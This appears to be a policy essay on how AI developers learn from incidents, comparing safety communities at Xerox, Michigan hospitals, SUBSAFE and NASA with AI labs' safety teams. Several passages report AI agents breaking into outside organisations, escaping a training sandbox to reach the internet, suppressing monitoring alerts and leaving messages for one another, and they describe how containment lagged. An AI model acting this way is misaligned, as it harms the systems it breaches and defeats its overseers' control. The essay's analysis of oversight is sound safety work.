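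Incidents can improve launch reviews too. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model that staff had tried on long tasks. It failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to write new tests. Later models will face those tests even if their reviewers have never heard of the original problem.

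### Old incidents at other companies

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the break-ins happened during misconfigured tests and dated back to April. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up a test wrongly (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

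The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led the other companies to search their records, although they may have had other reasons. At least one of Anthropic's models had reached a real organisation's systems in the spring, and the public heard about it more than three months later. That delay is more revealing than the break-ins. Anthropic could have recognised the event at once and said nothing, but more likely, nobody recognised it until there was a reason to look. If so, the company had the evidence in its records all along but didn't begin an incident review because nobody knew an incident had happened.

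OpenAI also found old incidents when its staff used the lessons from July to search the records of millions of past model runs. One of the incidents that have come to light since the summer happened in June, when OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

ITPro reports that the misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic came from a shared supplier, the testing firm Irregular. Staff at one company could correct their own test and never learn that competitors had the same problem. Peerally and colleagues make a similar complaint about hospitals, which tend to investigate each accident separately and so miss causes that recur elsewhere. The rule in the EU's *Code of Practice* about incidents involving similar models helps only if the affected company discloses enough detail for others to recognise the similarity.

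### What the first review had not fixed

The agent that reached an outside chatbot during training on 20 September did far less damage than the agents in July. But the incident came less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan of action, so it was an early test of that plan.

Detection had improved. In July OpenAI discovered what its agents had done only through a disclosure by the victim and an unrelated alert. In September its own monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. The training already penalised this behaviour but did not prevent it.

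Containment was still poor. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and that staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. That was about two hours past the deadline if the alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule. If it wasn't, OpenAI had set the bar for a serious alert too high, because an agent had just reached the internet from a system meant to keep it offline.

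The network protections were also incomplete. In August OpenAI had promised several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure would let an agent out. Those layers evidently did not yet cover the route used in the September incident, since OpenAI afterward added blocks at two separate layers and said that either would have prevented the access. OpenAI's safety case for the run had relied on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it.

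OpenAI responded more broadly than it had in early July, when it repaired one service and resumed testing. It abandoned the training of that model and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause was to last until staff had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system themselves to look for others that no agent had yet used.

### California's lawsuit

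On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including by publishing detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

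The warnings in May and June give the state's claim some support, but one team having seen a warning doesn't show that the people who approved the July tests knew of it. If OpenAI's account is right, the company failed to pass information on, which is serious but different from knowingly taking the risk. The outside reviewers can't settle the matter because their remit didn't include how OpenAI handled the warnings.

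Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

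If the figure of 80 cases is right, OpenAI has far more to learn from than one famous accident. Reviewers could ask which kinds of task most often lead agents to break out, or whether the same safeguard keeps failing. In early July they could have used only the cases already recognised, and it is unclear how many of the 80 OpenAI knew about then.

The lawsuit may also make companies less candid, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A developer's lawyers might conclude that short incident reports are safest. METR acknowledges that a related worry, about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, affected some of its judgement calls when it edited its analysis, though it stands by its conclusions. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer avoid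 trouble simply by keeping quiet.

### How long the lessons last

Organisations seem to learn more from failures than from successes. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit and compared how past failures and successes affected the chance that a later launch would fail. Failures improved later performance more than successes did, and the knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. One reason may be that people look for explanations after a failure but take a success as confirmation that they were right.

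A rocket company usually knows within hours that a launch has failed, but the events at Anthropic suggest that an AI developer may not know for months that a test has gone wrong. The rocket study therefore supports incident review as a way to learn from failures that a company has recognised. It is less reassuring about failures that are in the company's records but that no one has noticed yet.

Attention to safety after an incident does not last indefinitely. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) found that pharmaceutical companies concentrated on safety after a serious error and made fewer errors. As time passed without another serious error, their attention shifted to other goals and errors became more common, until the next serious one restarted the cycle. NASA reorganised its safety work after losing the space shuttle Challenger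 in 1986, and had to do so again after losing Columbia in 2003.

OpenAI is still early in such a cycle. The break-in led the company to move staff to security and safety work and accept expensive delays. It also gave the people who respond to alerts a stronger claim to stop a run. A safety team asking for these changes in May might have got very little. But the evidence so far covers only a few months, during which a second incident, a lawsuit and constant press coverage have kept management's attention on the subject.

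Some of the changes should last longer than others once interest fades. A blocked network route stays blocked until somebody changes the system, and a new test is still useful after its author leaves. But every day, monitoring uses computing power that researchers would like for their own work. The 30-minute rule may be the most fragile, because it requires a tired employee to halt an expensive run on an uncertain alarm, perhaps after a year of false alarms.

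## Do standing communities work in other fields?

Managers pay for safety work after an accident because they remember what went wrong. A standing group is supposed to keep watching after that memory fades. Evidence on whether such groups do so comes from photocopier repair, the care of very ill patients, and the building of submarines and spacecraft. Most of this evidence compares a standing group with what came before it, rather than with a triggered review that had the same authority.

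### What the photocopier manual left out

In the 1980s Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, followed the technicians who repaired the company's photocopiers. Xerox had given them manuals built around decision trees, in which the result of each test determined whether to run another or replace a part. Brand explains in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* that the manuals weren't enough. The machines were so complex that each had its own quirks, and faults kept appearing that the engineers hadn't known about when they wrote the manuals. About half the problems came from customers misusing the machines.

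One technician told his colleagues about a copier that kept crashing and displaying the error code E053. Replacing the parts listed in the manual did not help. The fault was a short circuit in a component that manages the electric fields used in copying. In older machines, such a short had burned out a circuit board. Xerox had improved the board so that it survived, and the copier now shut down with a misleading code instead. The technician and a colleague spent four hours on the problem and found that if they let the machine crash often enough, a second code sometimes appeared. The manual's advice for that code led them to the faulty part.

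This is how a community of practice is supposed to produce knowledge. Someone finds a problem that isn't in the manual and works out the cause, often with a colleague who interprets the same facts differently. They tell the others over breakfast, and the next person who sees E053 doesn't lose four hours. The technicians also had a selfish reason to tell these stories, because they usually worked alone and nobody would hear of a clever repair unless they described it themselves.

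A story about a fault includes details of the situation as well as the part that may be broken. Orr and Crowfoot (1992), in *Design by Anecdote*, point out that these details help listeners judge whether the claim is sound and where it applies. A technician who hears the E053 story learns that it concerns machines with the new board and that the first code can't be trusted.

Drawing on Orr's research, Brown and Duguid (1991) argued in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* that companies try to understand and improve work through manuals, training programmes and job descriptions, but people usually work quite differently from what these describe. A company that relies on them overlooks much of what its staff learn and invent in informal communities, and may even damage those communities. When Orr's findings reached Xerox headquarters, some managers concluded that technicians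 were wasting time chatting and suggested cutting back on the chatting to save money.

However, all of Brown and Duguid's evidence came from Orr, and *What are communities of practice?* (Cox, 2005) gives good reasons to think the technicians were unusual. Their manual was particularly poor, though they still found it useful. Management threatened their status, which gave them a reason to stick together, and they had places to meet unsupervised. In a company with better documents and less free time, the same sort of community might never form.

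Xerox later tested whether the technicians' knowledge could help people who weren't at the breakfast. Its researchers built a database called Eureka, in which technicians recorded a problem, its cause and its solution, and experienced colleagues checked each tip. In France, the designers gave the system to 40 technicians and compared them with 40 similar technicians who didn't have it. After two months, the first group's parts costs and average repair times were about 10 per cent lower, according to Brand.

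The trial was small and short, and the people who ran it had designed the system. Even so, it is better evidence that the technicians' knowledge was worth money than Orr's stories are. It is weaker evidence for the value of a community, because people can use a database without meeting. Cox argues that a company that discovers a community of practice need not foster it, since managers may be able to turn its knowledge into an ordinary, centrally managed system. But Brand notes that Eureka left out most of what the local teams had learned about dealing with customers, who had caused half the trouble.

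### Communities in hospitals

Hospitals have set up many communities of practice, but few researchers have measured their effects. Ranmuthugala, Plumb and colleagues (2011), in *How and why are communities of practice established in the healthcare sector?*, searched for research published up to September 2009 and found 31 original studies and two earlier reviews. Seven of the original studies tried to measure effects. Twenty-four used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and most of those relied on a single method and a single source.

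The reviewers counted only one randomised controlled trial. It involved children's mental health workers who had to adopt a new assessment tool, some with a community's support and some without. After a year, the community's members knew more about the tool and used it more than the others did, but they were not significantly more likely to report that their practice had changed. In another study, family doctors formed a community to improve their referral letters to specialists. The letters got better, but only five of the 15 doctors finished the study, and they were probably the keenest.

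Several of the more impressive results came from programmes that combined a community with other changes, such as training or new procedures. Ranmuthugala and colleagues therefore concluded that communities may help, but that it was hard to attribute the improvement to the communities.

The same difficulty affects the most famous programme of this kind, the Keystone project in Michigan. Intensive care patients often have a catheter in a large vein near the heart, and bacteria that enter through it can cause a fatal bloodstream infection. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) asked staff to follow five procedures already supported by good evidence: wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, cover themselves and the patient properly, avoid inserting catheters at the groin where possible,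 and remove catheters the patient no longer needed.

Each unit chose at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work. These leaders joined conference calls every other week, received coaching from the researchers and met leaders from the rest of the state twice a year. Their units used a checklist and kept the necessary supplies on a cart. Staff stopped a colleague who skipped a step, except in emergencies. Every month the teams learned how many infections their patients had caught.

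The researchers measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days, with each day a patient had a catheter counted as one. Across 103 units, the average rate fell from 7.7 before the programme to 1.4 between 16 and 18 months after it began. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units then had no recorded infections. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated an overall reduction of 66 per cent.

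The study had no control group, though such a large fall is hard to dismiss. Pronovost and colleagues couldn't assign units at random because every team wanted the programme and wanted to choose when to start. Also, 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the programme, mostly because they had begun straight away. The fall was at least as large among the 53 units that reported continuously from the beginning, so the missing figures are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers did not test which parts of the programme had worked.

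### Was it the checklist or the community?

*Explaining Michigan* (Mary Dixon-Woods and others, 2011) argued that the checklist, which many people credited, was only part of a more complicated process. Doctors had long had infection guidelines and had often ignored them, so a shorter one alone seemed unlikely to have made so much difference.

*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) summarises the six mechanisms that the earlier paper proposed. Units wanted to do what other units were doing, and frequent meetings strengthened that pressure and let staff exchange advice. Participants came to see infections as a social problem that they could solve themselves. The programme's activities encouraged a culture of commitment, and infection figures made it harder for a unit to pretend that all was well. The organisers relied mainly on persuasion but occasionally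 threatened lagging units with sanctions.

The head of a unit may believe that some infections are unavoidable in very sick patients, and a checklist will not necessarily change her mind. But if she hears at a meeting that a similar unit has gone six months without an infection, and the nurse who leads the work there explains how, she has to find another excuse or change what her staff do.

The theory is plausible, but it was developed after the result was known and drew on the experience of the team that ran the programme. The government's National Patient Safety Agency came closer to testing the theory when it repeated the project in more than 200 intensive care units in England between 2009 and 2011.

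| | Keystone, Michigan | Matching Michigan, England |
|---|---|---|
| Average infections per 1,000 catheter-days at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 in the first group of adult units to join |
| Average at the end | 1.4 | 1.48 |
| Contact between units | Calls every other week and statewide meetings twice a year | Two training events for each group, then poorly attended calls and online seminars |
| Leadership | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
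| Comparison group | None in the original study | Units that were waiting to join |

England matched Michigan's final infection rate, but units joined the programme in four groups, and those still waiting improved as fast as those already taking part. Each new group started at roughly the rate the previous one had reached after joining. Infections that patients had caught elsewhere in the hospital, which the programme did not target, fell at the same rate. The government had pressed English hospitals for years to reduce infections, and they were improving anyway. Without the waiting groups for comparison, evaluators might have credited the programme with the whole fall.

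Researchers who observed 19 units for about 910 hours found that staff in most of them gave the Matching Michigan programme little credit. Of the 17 units that took part, one had transformed its practices, five had strengthened work already under way, and 11 had changed little. Only two units consistently used the checklist while inserting catheters.

England never really created a community, so its results don't show that communities are ineffective. Units in the programme did not meet again after their training. Most staff thought their own practice was typical, and they had few chances to discover otherwise. But the results do weaken the case that a community is necessary, because many units had reached low infection rates through earlier campaigns, local leadership and their own gradual improvements.

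The Michigan programme as a whole has stronger support. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a later trial that randomly assigned hospitals in a new setting to the programme, and those hospitals reduced infections faster than the existing trend. They also cite a comparison of 95 Michigan hospitals with 364 others in the region, in which deaths in hospital fell in Michigan relative to the others, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more. Neither study separates the effect of the community from the effects of the checklist, the supplies and the infection figures.

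The one English unit that did transform itself suggests that, to change behaviour, a community needs information it cannot easily explain away and the backing of someone powerful enough to make others comply. The unit's staff had assumed they had no serious problem until they compared their infection rate with others'. A determined senior doctor then won over his colleagues and had a senior nurse watch each insertion, with permission to interrupt senior and junior doctors alike.

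After the programme, England also set out to track infections on a permanent basis. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* traces the origin of a national surveillance programme to wide variation in how hospitals detected and reported infections. Several professions began working together in 2011 to create a common national tracking system, and the surveillance programme's first six years of results cover April 2017 to March 2023.

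### Submarines and space shuttles

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is much less voluntary than a community of practice. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought that a pipe had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the crew could not then surface. SUBSAFE covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it recover from flooding.

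Builders must keep documents proving that the design, materials, workmanship and tests of those parts meet the requirements. A submarine cannot begin sea trials until the Navy has certified it, and its crew and shipyards must maintain the certification throughout its life. Specialists outside the office responsible for cost and schedule decide which technical solutions are acceptable. Auditors inspect both the submarines and the organisations that do the work. In the mid-1980s the Navy reviewed the programme to check whether discipline had slipped, and then set up an independent office for submarine safety and quality.

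Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. The Navy has lost one since SUBSAFE began, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

The comparison overstates the programme's effect a little, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats. In the 18 or so years from the end of the Second World War to the loss of the Thresher, the Navy lost three submarines, including the Thresher. At that rate, it would have lost about ten more by 2026. It has lost one, which is unlikely to be luck, though better submarines and training must have contributed. We also can't tell how much of the improvement is due to the standing organisation, because SUBSAFE also requires certification before sea trials, which is a form of launch review. SUBSAFE is evidence for combining a standing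 organisation with launch reviews under an authority that a project manager can't overrule.

NASA had standing safety staff too, but they did not prevent the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing when the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that foam had come loose on most earlier flights for which it had pictures. Because those shuttles had returned safely, managers had come to treat foam loss, which breached the design requirements, as a maintenance problem.

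While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. According to the board, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the programme should have required proof that it was safe. Safety staff attended the meetings but remained passive, and engineers with doubts couldn't rely on them to press the matter.

The board looked beyond the individuals to how NASA paid for safety work. Much of the safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for funding and lacked the means to do its own detailed analyses, so safety staff who wanted to challenge the programme needed its money and its engineers' calculations. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, that would control exceptions to safety requirements and have no responsibility for schedules or costs. It cited SUBSAFE as one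 of the models.

In 2003 NASA also created a standing body called the NASA Engineering and Safety Center. It has a small permanent staff and brings in specialists from across NASA, industry and universities to test and analyse difficult problems. Anyone in the agency can ask for its help. Project teams do not have to accept its recommendations, but unlike the safety staff of early 2003, the centre can pay for tests from its own budget.

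The shuttle made 22 more flights before it retired in 2011, without losing a crew. That record is weak evidence that the reforms made flights safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two-in-three chance of completing the next 22 safely without any changes. The case for the new centre is therefore that it removed a weakness the board had identified.

### Shared mistakes, closed doors and lost time

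A community can spread mistakes as efficiently as good repairs. *Limits to Communities of Practice* (Roberts, 2006) argues that a community's shared habits of thought can make its members resist new knowledge. Years of experience with foam made it look harmless to NASA's engineers and managers. More meetings among the same people might only have made them more confident that it was harmless.

A standing community benefits from including people who trained elsewhere and from having an independent measurement. In the English intensive care unit that transformed itself, staff learned from an infection rate that what they had been telling one another was wrong. But staff in other English units dismissed high rates as bad data, and some accepted low rates that nobody had collected carefully enough to trust.

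Power is a more serious problem, because it affects whose story the others believe. Roberts argues that influential members can impose their own interpretation on a community, and that people share less when they don't trust one another. Cox finds that Brown and Duguid lose sight of conflict and portray the technicians as equals. Hospital staff were not equals. One junior doctor in the English study described inserting catheters wearing only gloves for protection, because a senior doctor did it that way and would make life miserable for anyone who objected. The junior doctor was learning from an experienced practitioner, as newcomers to a community are meant to, but was learning a practice that risked infecting patients.

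Formal reviews have powerful members too, but they at least have rules about who may speak and who decides. A community that relies on goodwill needs someone with authority to protect members who speak up, as the senior doctor did when he told the nurses to interrupt him.

Communities also shut people out. The technicians told their stories in dense jargon, which saved them time but would have baffled a manager. When Xerox gave them radios for talking to one another, they insisted that managers stay off the air. Brand reports that their district manager agreed, and the technicians said the radios helped them diagnose faults and train newcomers. Privacy probably made them more willing to admit they were stuck.

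It also had a drawback for Xerox. The company had no formal process for adding what technicians recorded in Eureka to its manuals, though engineers helped check the tips. A group may need to talk where managers cannot hear, and to tell managers separately what it has found.

Even a useful community fades if its members have no time for it. Xerox expected technicians in Canada to write and check tips for Eureka on top of their normal workload. The planners of the radio experiment had resolved to let technicians keep any time the radios saved, and Orr and Crowfoot noted the risk that the company would increase the workload instead. Headquarters did something similar when it decided that it could employ fewer technicians because they were more efficient. It also bought cheaper, shorter-range radios, which made it harder for technicians across the district to reach one another.

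Xerox's managers had reason to act as they did, because the cost of a conversation appears in this month's accounts but nobody records the four-hour repair it prevents next year. The Michigan programme avoided some of this difficulty because it had outside funding, hospitals supplied staff to run it, and the infections it prevented were expensive. A community without such visible savings will need a manager willing to defend, on weaker evidence, the time it takes.

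### What carries over to AI developers

Like the photocopier technicians, staff at an AI developer work with complicated systems that fail in ways nobody wrote down beforehand. The person who sees a strange failure often isn't the one who needs to know about it, as OpenAI found with its agents' message boards.

AI models change much faster than copiers did, however. Xerox kept its 4000 copier, introduced in 1970, in use far longer than planned, so technicians had years to learn its faults. An AI developer may replace a model within months. Its staff may then apply an old story to a new model that behaves differently, or become less careful because a familiar weakness has disappeared. Stories about how a test misled people, or how an agent got around a network restriction, should stay useful longer than stories about one model's behavior. Even these need checking, which a community could do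 by rerunning its old cases on each new model.

Michigan's hospital units also had a standard way to count infections, using a national definition that trained staff in each hospital applied. Pronovost and colleagues warned that most other patient safety problems lacked anything similar. An AI developer could count how often agents leave their permitted environment per thousand test runs, but the figure would rise if monitoring improved or the tests became harder, so a safety group that did its job well might appear to be making things worse. For the most severe harms, the developer is in NASA's position, since years without a disaster may be little evidence that its precautions work.

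Michigan's doctors and nurses had another advantage, because research already supported all five procedures. The community's task was to get people to follow them every time. AI developers have some equivalents, such as testing a model with the tools its users will have. But for many problems, including agents that behave differently when they recognise a test, no one has a remedy as dependable as washing hands. A community may therefore spread a favourite technique widely before anyone knows whether it works. Orr's technicians also invented many of their remedies, but they could test them by switching on the copier.

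The lessons about money and authority carry over better, because they depend on how people behave in organisations rather than on the machine. If a product team pays for its own safety staff and controls the computing power they need for tests, those staff may have as much trouble challenging a launch as NASA's safety staff had challenging the shuttle programme. A developer could remove one obstacle by paying for the tests from a separate budget. It could remove another by giving engineers from other teams regular hours for a safety community and having a senior manager protect those hours when a deadline approaches.

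Comparisons between units will be harder to reproduce inside an AI developer. Michigan had more than a hundred intensive care units doing the same procedure, so a poor result stood out. Teams inside one developer often share models, tools and assumptions, and perhaps only one team does a particular kind of test. The most useful comparison might be with a competitor, but a developer that explains how it trains and tests its models gives away much more than a hospital that explains how it prevents infections.

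## Which standing safety groups do AI developers have?

An AI developer's safety policy usually states who can make which decisions. It is much less likely to mention informal groups, such as a few engineers who meet weekly to compare strange test results. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about developers' committees, something about their safety teams, and very little about any communities of practice. If a company's documents don't mention a community, that is only weak evidence that the company doesn't have one.

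### Committees, teams and champions

The table lists standing safety groups that four developers have described. Google DeepMind described its councils in April 2025 and Microsoft described its champions in 2021, so these groups may have changed since.

| Group | Members | Work | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Safety leaders whom management appoints for a year at a time | Oversees the *Preparedness Framework* and assesses models before launch | Recommends, while the chief executive or a delegate decides |
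| OpenAI's platform safety teams | Dedicated staff | Write rules for users and monitor models after release | Can act against users who break the rules |
| OpenAI's incident response teams | Staff who handle incidents | Find the cause and extent of an incident | Can act to contain it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Members of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Oversees safety and security across the company | Can demand reports, and the full board can reverse decisions |
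| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake in the company | Receives regular briefings on Anthropic's safety policy | Can request outside reviews of risk reports and approves the reviewers |
| Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | A group led by co-founder Shane Legg | Analyses the risks of very capable AI | Recommends safety measures |
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | A group with two senior managers as chairs | Compares research and projects with Google's AI principles | Advises research and product teams |
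| Microsoft's Responsible AI Champs | Employees whom their leaders nominate | Help colleagues apply the company's rules | Advise, and pass difficult cases upward |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* announced the creation of the Safety Advisory Group in 2023, and OpenAI has called the group "cross-functional" ever since. The term means that members come from different parts of the company, but doesn't imply that they develop methods together. When the group needs a final decision, the chair makes it, and the group can review a sudden danger on a fast track. Unlike a community of practice, it isn't open to anyone with interest and useful knowledge.

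Members of the group serve one-year terms, which are meant to keep its perspectives fresh, and OpenAI can reappoint them for continuity. Turnover helps a complacent committee, but a departing member may be the only one who remembers why a reassuring test turned out to be wrong. The group can also recommend longer-term changes or investments that future models will need, which tend to be neglected when a launch deadline is near.

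OpenAI lets any employee request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, apart from some highly sensitive details. An engineer who requests the summary can then object if she has seen the model do better than the summary suggests.

In an update on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) described another way knowledge could spread. Its platform safety teams watch how models behave once customers are using them, then pass what they learn to "upstream" teams that work on models before release. How well this works depends on how the teams communicate. Test designers may learn from a monthly report that a certain kind of misuse has doubled, but in a meeting they can also ask what the users were trying to do and whether an existing test would have caught it.

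The incident response teams could supply similar lessons. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI investigates the root cause of an incident and works on a lasting solution, but a retrospective to record what it learned is optional (OpenAI "may" hold one). This is unfortunate, because the record would most help teams that haven't had the same failure.

The board committee is further from daily work but has more authority. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano to the committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. Christiano previously worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government, so he should be able to recognise a weak test, though the committee still has to know which test to ask about.

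Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained some of its powers in April 2026. According to the changelog of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), a version from that month let the Trust request outside reviews, gave it a say over who conducts them, and required the company to brief it regularly. Trustees can use these powers to check the work of Anthropic's safety staff, but they don't do that work themselves. In 2024, Anthropic also planned to set up an Executive Risk Council to oversee and periodically review its security programmes.

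The same log records that in 2024 Anthropic found some of its tests had omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company then began systematically tracking such gaps, which is closer to a shared practice. A written list can stay in use after the team that wrote it has gone, though a new tester may still need someone to explain which gaps matter for the next model.

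Anthropic's 2024 plans for filters against dangerous requests also gave different groups a reason to exchange information. Staff would update the filters using lessons from monitoring, incident response, attacks by internal and outside testers, and a scheme that pays people to report weaknesses. The need for this information may connect the groups more reliably than inviting them to a monthly meeting.

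Of the bodies in the table, Microsoft's champions are the closest to a community of practice, because they work in many teams and share a concern. But their leaders nominate them, and much of their job is to spread rules that a central office has written. Xerox's technicians, by contrast, became valuable by discovering what was missing from the manual. Champions function as a community if they compare difficult cases and persuade the central office to change its rules, but they are closer to a training programme if they only explain the rules to colleagues.

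### OpenAI's teams since 2023

OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams several times in three years. Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety, left in July 2023. In December, Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) relayed a report that the company had stopped looking for a successor and was replacing his division with three teams. Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Superalignment on controlling AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on assessing the dangers of new models.

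OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. The same month, it announced the board's Safety and Security Committee to oversee safety work. The committee can ask whether the company does enough research on controlling future systems, but it can't do that research, which was Superalignment's job.

That August, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people who focused mainly on safety and preparedness for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were "being increasingly marginalized". AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Kokotajlo had no access to the private discussions of OpenAI's leaders, so his account is better evidence of how safety staff felt than of what the leaders intended.

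OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Its members moved to other teams. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* quotes him as writing that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading developer, nor the world was ready for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that whether everyone would be ready in time was a separate question.

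OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported that OpenAI had given the team's members other roles and made its leader the company's "chief futurist". He described the team as working to keep AI systems safe and trustworthy. But Ftrain quotes a different opening to the same article, in which the team's purpose was to explain OpenAI's mission to the public and the company's own employees. If the second description is right, the team's closure is weak evidence of how much safety work OpenAI does.

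Counting closed teams is therefore a poor way to measure that work. The three teams had different jobs, and at least two had members who moved elsewhere in the company. A biologist who changes managers can still test models. However, colleagues who no longer work together may stop comparing results, and a practice they built over two years can disappear without anyone deciding to abandon it.

The next change, in July 2026, affected OpenAI's whole safety organisation. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in a new role as vice-president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), relaying a Wired report, says that the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese.

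News of the reorganisation came out on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, so the reorganisation was not a response to the break-in. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had now placed safety under a research leader twice in less than two years. The first attempt may not have gone far enough, or the company may have outgrown it.

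### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in October 2023 to study whether its most advanced models could cause a catastrophe and to design protections. The team's subjects included cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, and models that could copy themselves, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 and now handles it through other policies.

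In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for catastrophic AI risks at the end of July. According to CTech's summary of the report, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, existing groups took over the team's duties, with different teams responsible for subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. Infobae reports that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that can improve itself.

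An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim, saying in a statement, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, by then described as head of safety.

Constantin (2026) reported the closure in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* without asking OpenAI for comment, and later added the denial. She notes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputes the new division of responsibilities.

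OpenAI and the Financial Times therefore agree that OpenAI has specialists in charge of separate dangers, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. OpenAI's description is reasonable if the specialists meet every week, share a budget and write a joint assessment of each model. If each works mainly with colleagues in one subject and they share only a boss, the Financial Times's description is more accurate.

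OpenAI's statement doesn't settle this or make clear who leads the team. In May, the *Frontier Governance Framework* listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it, but the August statement names only Jain.

Constantin's statement that "no single team now holds the whole picture" may be true of the teams that run the tests, but Jain supervises all three subjects, and the Safety Advisory Group receives reports on each. A danger that doesn't fit into one of the subjects could still go unnoticed. The Hugging Face break-in involved attacks on computer systems, but also agents that left messages for one another and took on one another's goals. A cybersecurity specialist might assume that another team was responsible for investigating the messages.

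### Inside the research division or outside it?

In his memo, Chen argued for integration on the grounds that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He later told Wired that safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. According to CTech, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument for the July changes, saying that more powerful technology required stronger safeguards and that research, safety, security and model development should work more closely together.

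AI developers have good reason to involve safety staff early. Suppose a training method rewards agents for never giving up, even on tasks they can't solve. A safety researcher who notices this in the second week can ask colleagues to change the reward. One who first sees the finished model shortly before launch may only be able to add a monitor or recommend a delay. Early involvement also teaches the researcher how the model was made, which may suggest a test that an outsider would miss.

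Critics worry that when the researcher asks for a change, an executive responsible for both research progress and safety may settle any conflict between the two herself, without involving anyone whose main job is to prevent harm. Because Glaese also runs research, she could not serve as the separate risk executive that the EU's *Code of Practice* describes, although OpenAI could give that task to someone else.

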